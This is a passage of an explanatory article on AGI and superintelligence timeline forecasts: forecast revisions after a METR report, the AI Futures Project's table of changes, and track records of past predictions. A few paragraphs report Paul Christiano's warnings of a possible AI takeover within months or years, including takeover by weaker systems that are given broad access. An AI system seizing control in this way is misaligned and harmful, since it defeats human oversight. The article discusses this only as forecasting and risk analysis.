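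Open forecasting sites give much earlier dates than the panel. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities, and Manifold, a play-money prediction market, that gave even odds of AGI by 2030. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that Metaculus forecasts of AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. People choose which questions to answer on these sites, so those who find AGI plausible and interesting probably have more influence there than in LEAP. Each question also has its own definition of AGI, and a system can technically meet one without being able to replace a professional.

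### Who moved in November 2026

Within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, several well-known people gave new forecasts. Paul Christiano's change of view got the most attention. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and his essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) is the best-known argument that AI will transform the economy over years, with visible warning, instead of in one sudden jump.

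Christiano was already worried before METR's report. In September he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). During three days of talks in November, he told his audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he expected very rapid progress very soon and thought a takeover was possible within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

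His forecasts are about takeover, which could happen without superintelligence if companies give weaker systems enough access. They also contradict his older essay less than they seem to. A gradual takeoff, as he described it, starts earlier than a sudden one because AI speeds up the economy before it reaches human level. He did not dispute that an intelligence explosion would eventually follow.

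Patel also shortened his timeline. In 2025 he thought AI would take until about 2032 to learn on the job as easily as a person does, and he considered this the main ability that models lacked. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, he expected superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is the harder milestone, so his view changed by more than the two years between the dates.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast less than the AI Futures Project did, and put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thought many of the November revisions were late corrections. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, so he asked what people had expected METR to find.

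This is a good point, since news that a forecaster already expected should barely change the forecast. A large change in November makes sense for people who had doubted the companies' statements, which was reasonable while no outsider had checked them.

Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. Tadepalli, for instance, still does not expect superintelligence in 2027, and Davidson remains unsure whether there will be an explosion. METR's report covers the period before AI research is automated, so someone who expects the bottlenecks to appear only after that should have changed their date for SAR, but not necessarily their date for superintelligence.

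### Four revisions in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed record of changing forecasts. The dates below are medians. The milestone changes partway down, and SAR is a later milestone than the other two.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | First forecast, with *AI 2027* |
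| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model in which early AI tools speed up research less |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Better models than expected, and Kokotajlo's lower bar for AC |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | – | Coding uplift replaces time horizons |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's December revision moved its model's forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. The project said the change came mainly from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence about AI itself. If correcting a model's equations can move its forecast by several years, the forecast was never accurate to within a year, whatever range was published with it.

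Kokotajlo noticed that the model clashed with his intuition. He could not believe that AC was more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. Lifland set his date a year and a half later than his model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes. If the November forecasts are roughly right, Kokotajlo's intuition was more accurate than the model, and Lifland adjusted his date in the wrong direction.

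The largest surprise came in the shortest-range forecast. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Even if a forecaster's probabilities are sound, events given a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times, so one of them proves little. But this forecast looked only three months ahead, and it concerned the quantity the model was built to predict. Either the project's ranges were too narrow or METR's estimate is too high, and in both cases the project would have reason to widen its ranges.

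Revisions alone don't prove that forecasts are worthless, though critics sometimes treat them as proof. Someone who never changed a forecast during nineteen months of rapid news would be ignoring evidence. The direction of the changes is more informative. Forecasters who always revise in the same direction are making a correctable mistake, since they could make the next revision now. The AI Futures Project does not show that pattern, because it moved its forecast later and then earlier twice.

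The size of the changes provides another test. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have shown that if a forecaster reacts correctly to news, the squared changes in a probability *p* should add up, on average, to

*p* × (1 − *p*)

by the time the answer is known. For a forecast that begins at 30%, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose the forecaster goes from 30% to 10%, back to 30%, and up to 60%, and the event then happens. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.33. One total above 0.21 could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose totals are usually too high is overreacting to news. The AI Futures Project has too few settled forecasts for anyone to apply the test to it yet.

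### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of superintelligence, but many forecasts of smaller advances have reached their target dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including those he made as a LEAP panellist, with 18 months of results.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
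| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most panellists: about 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
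| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion at Anthropic |
| AI solves a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list | AI Impacts' researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public were furthest behind actual AI progress, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but their statements were fairly accurate if "in six months" is read as "in six to 18 months".

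The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents had put such a problem 27 years away, in about 2050, and the later round put it slightly further off. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after that. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". After an error this large, the same group's estimates of when AI will write good machine learning papers deserve very little weight.

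Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts being too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who treats the first rise as a gain of just two points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12% in the next step.

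Superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risks also underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament, held in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall across 38 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. Both overestimated how quickly climate technology would improve, so their error on AI was not just the result of general caution about technology.

Other predictions have failed by being too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public claims. It had settled five by September, and only the prediction that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five claims are too few to estimate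 a success rate, and a site that looks for bold predictions will find many overconfident ones.

The two records are fairly consistent. Panels answering precise questions about benchmarks and revenue have underestimated the pace of progress, while famous people making broad claims about jobs or general intelligence have overestimated it. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. High test scores have come years before the changes in ordinary work that people associated with them.

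**Older predictions.** The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on computing power have done surprisingly well. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the human brain and expected AGI in the late 2020s, when few experts would have agreed. Hans Moravec had used the same method in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's much more careful 2020 version had a median of 2050. But until AGI arrives, the case that Kurzweil and Legg did well rests mostly on their dates matching current forecasts, which are themselves untested.

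Forecasters who are good at predicting capabilities may be poor at predicting how governments and the public will respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". The essay correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and AI agents that work in teams, but its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, which would make a good record on capabilities a weaker guide to whether a forecaster's dates are right.

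Generalist forecasters may be more useful here. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar describes a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, that gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. Oscar calculates that adding the panel's estimates to the AI Futures Project's forecast would move the median arrival date for TED-AI seven to nine months later, assuming that a slowdown is equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise arrive. But a year of unusually fast progress might well frighten governments into acting.

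### Weighing surveys against models

Surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, as Sarma and colleagues note, but they share some of their evidence. Panellists and traders read METR's graphs, and the AI Futures Project builds its model partly from them. The methods are therefore less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they call the agreement a stronger signal. In November, Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project all changed their forecasts after the same report by a small team at one company. Their agreement shows that several careful people found the report convincing, but the report is still one piece of evidence. If METR overestimated the acceleration, their forecasts are probably all too early.

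Selection biases each group's forecasts differently. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to spend years modelling it, as the conference members in Müller and Bostrom's poll illustrate. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is usually right, but that habit works badly when a quantity doubles every few months. Low response rates are less worrying than they seem, because Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the journal version of the 2023 survey that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates.

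Forecasters also have different incentives. A company that is raising money benefits when investors believe that its technology will soon transform the economy. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI down, and forecasting an early date helps its case. A professor who has called the technology overrated for years would be embarrassed to change position. These incentives don't show that any of them is wrong, but they are a reason to prefer forecasts that state a number and a date in advance, because forecasters risk embarrassment if those turn out to be wrong.

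For the date of automated research, models deserve more weight than surveys. They use recent measurements, their assumptions can be examined and criticized, and surveys have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress on this type of question. For the interval after automated research, no method has a track record. Survey respondents are mostly reacting to an argument, and the models extend trends beyond the range of their data. A forecaster should therefore consider both short and long intervals possible, including one of decades.

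Combining forecasts is simple arithmetic once the weights are chosen. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of TED-AI before 2028 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2039, while a panel gives 3% and 80%. Someone who trusts the model twice as much as the panel should put the chance before 2028 at about 41% and the chance after 2039 at about 33%. Most of the early probability comes from the model and most of the late probability from the panel. The combined median would fall somewhere in the 2030s, but reporting it alone would hide that neither source gives that decade an especially high probability.

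AI systems may soon provide another source of forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how much of this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as what would happen to AI progress if a government intervened. Questions about superintelligence are even less like those the systems have practised on, and an AI trained on the same reports and arguments that everyone else reads would share their errors.
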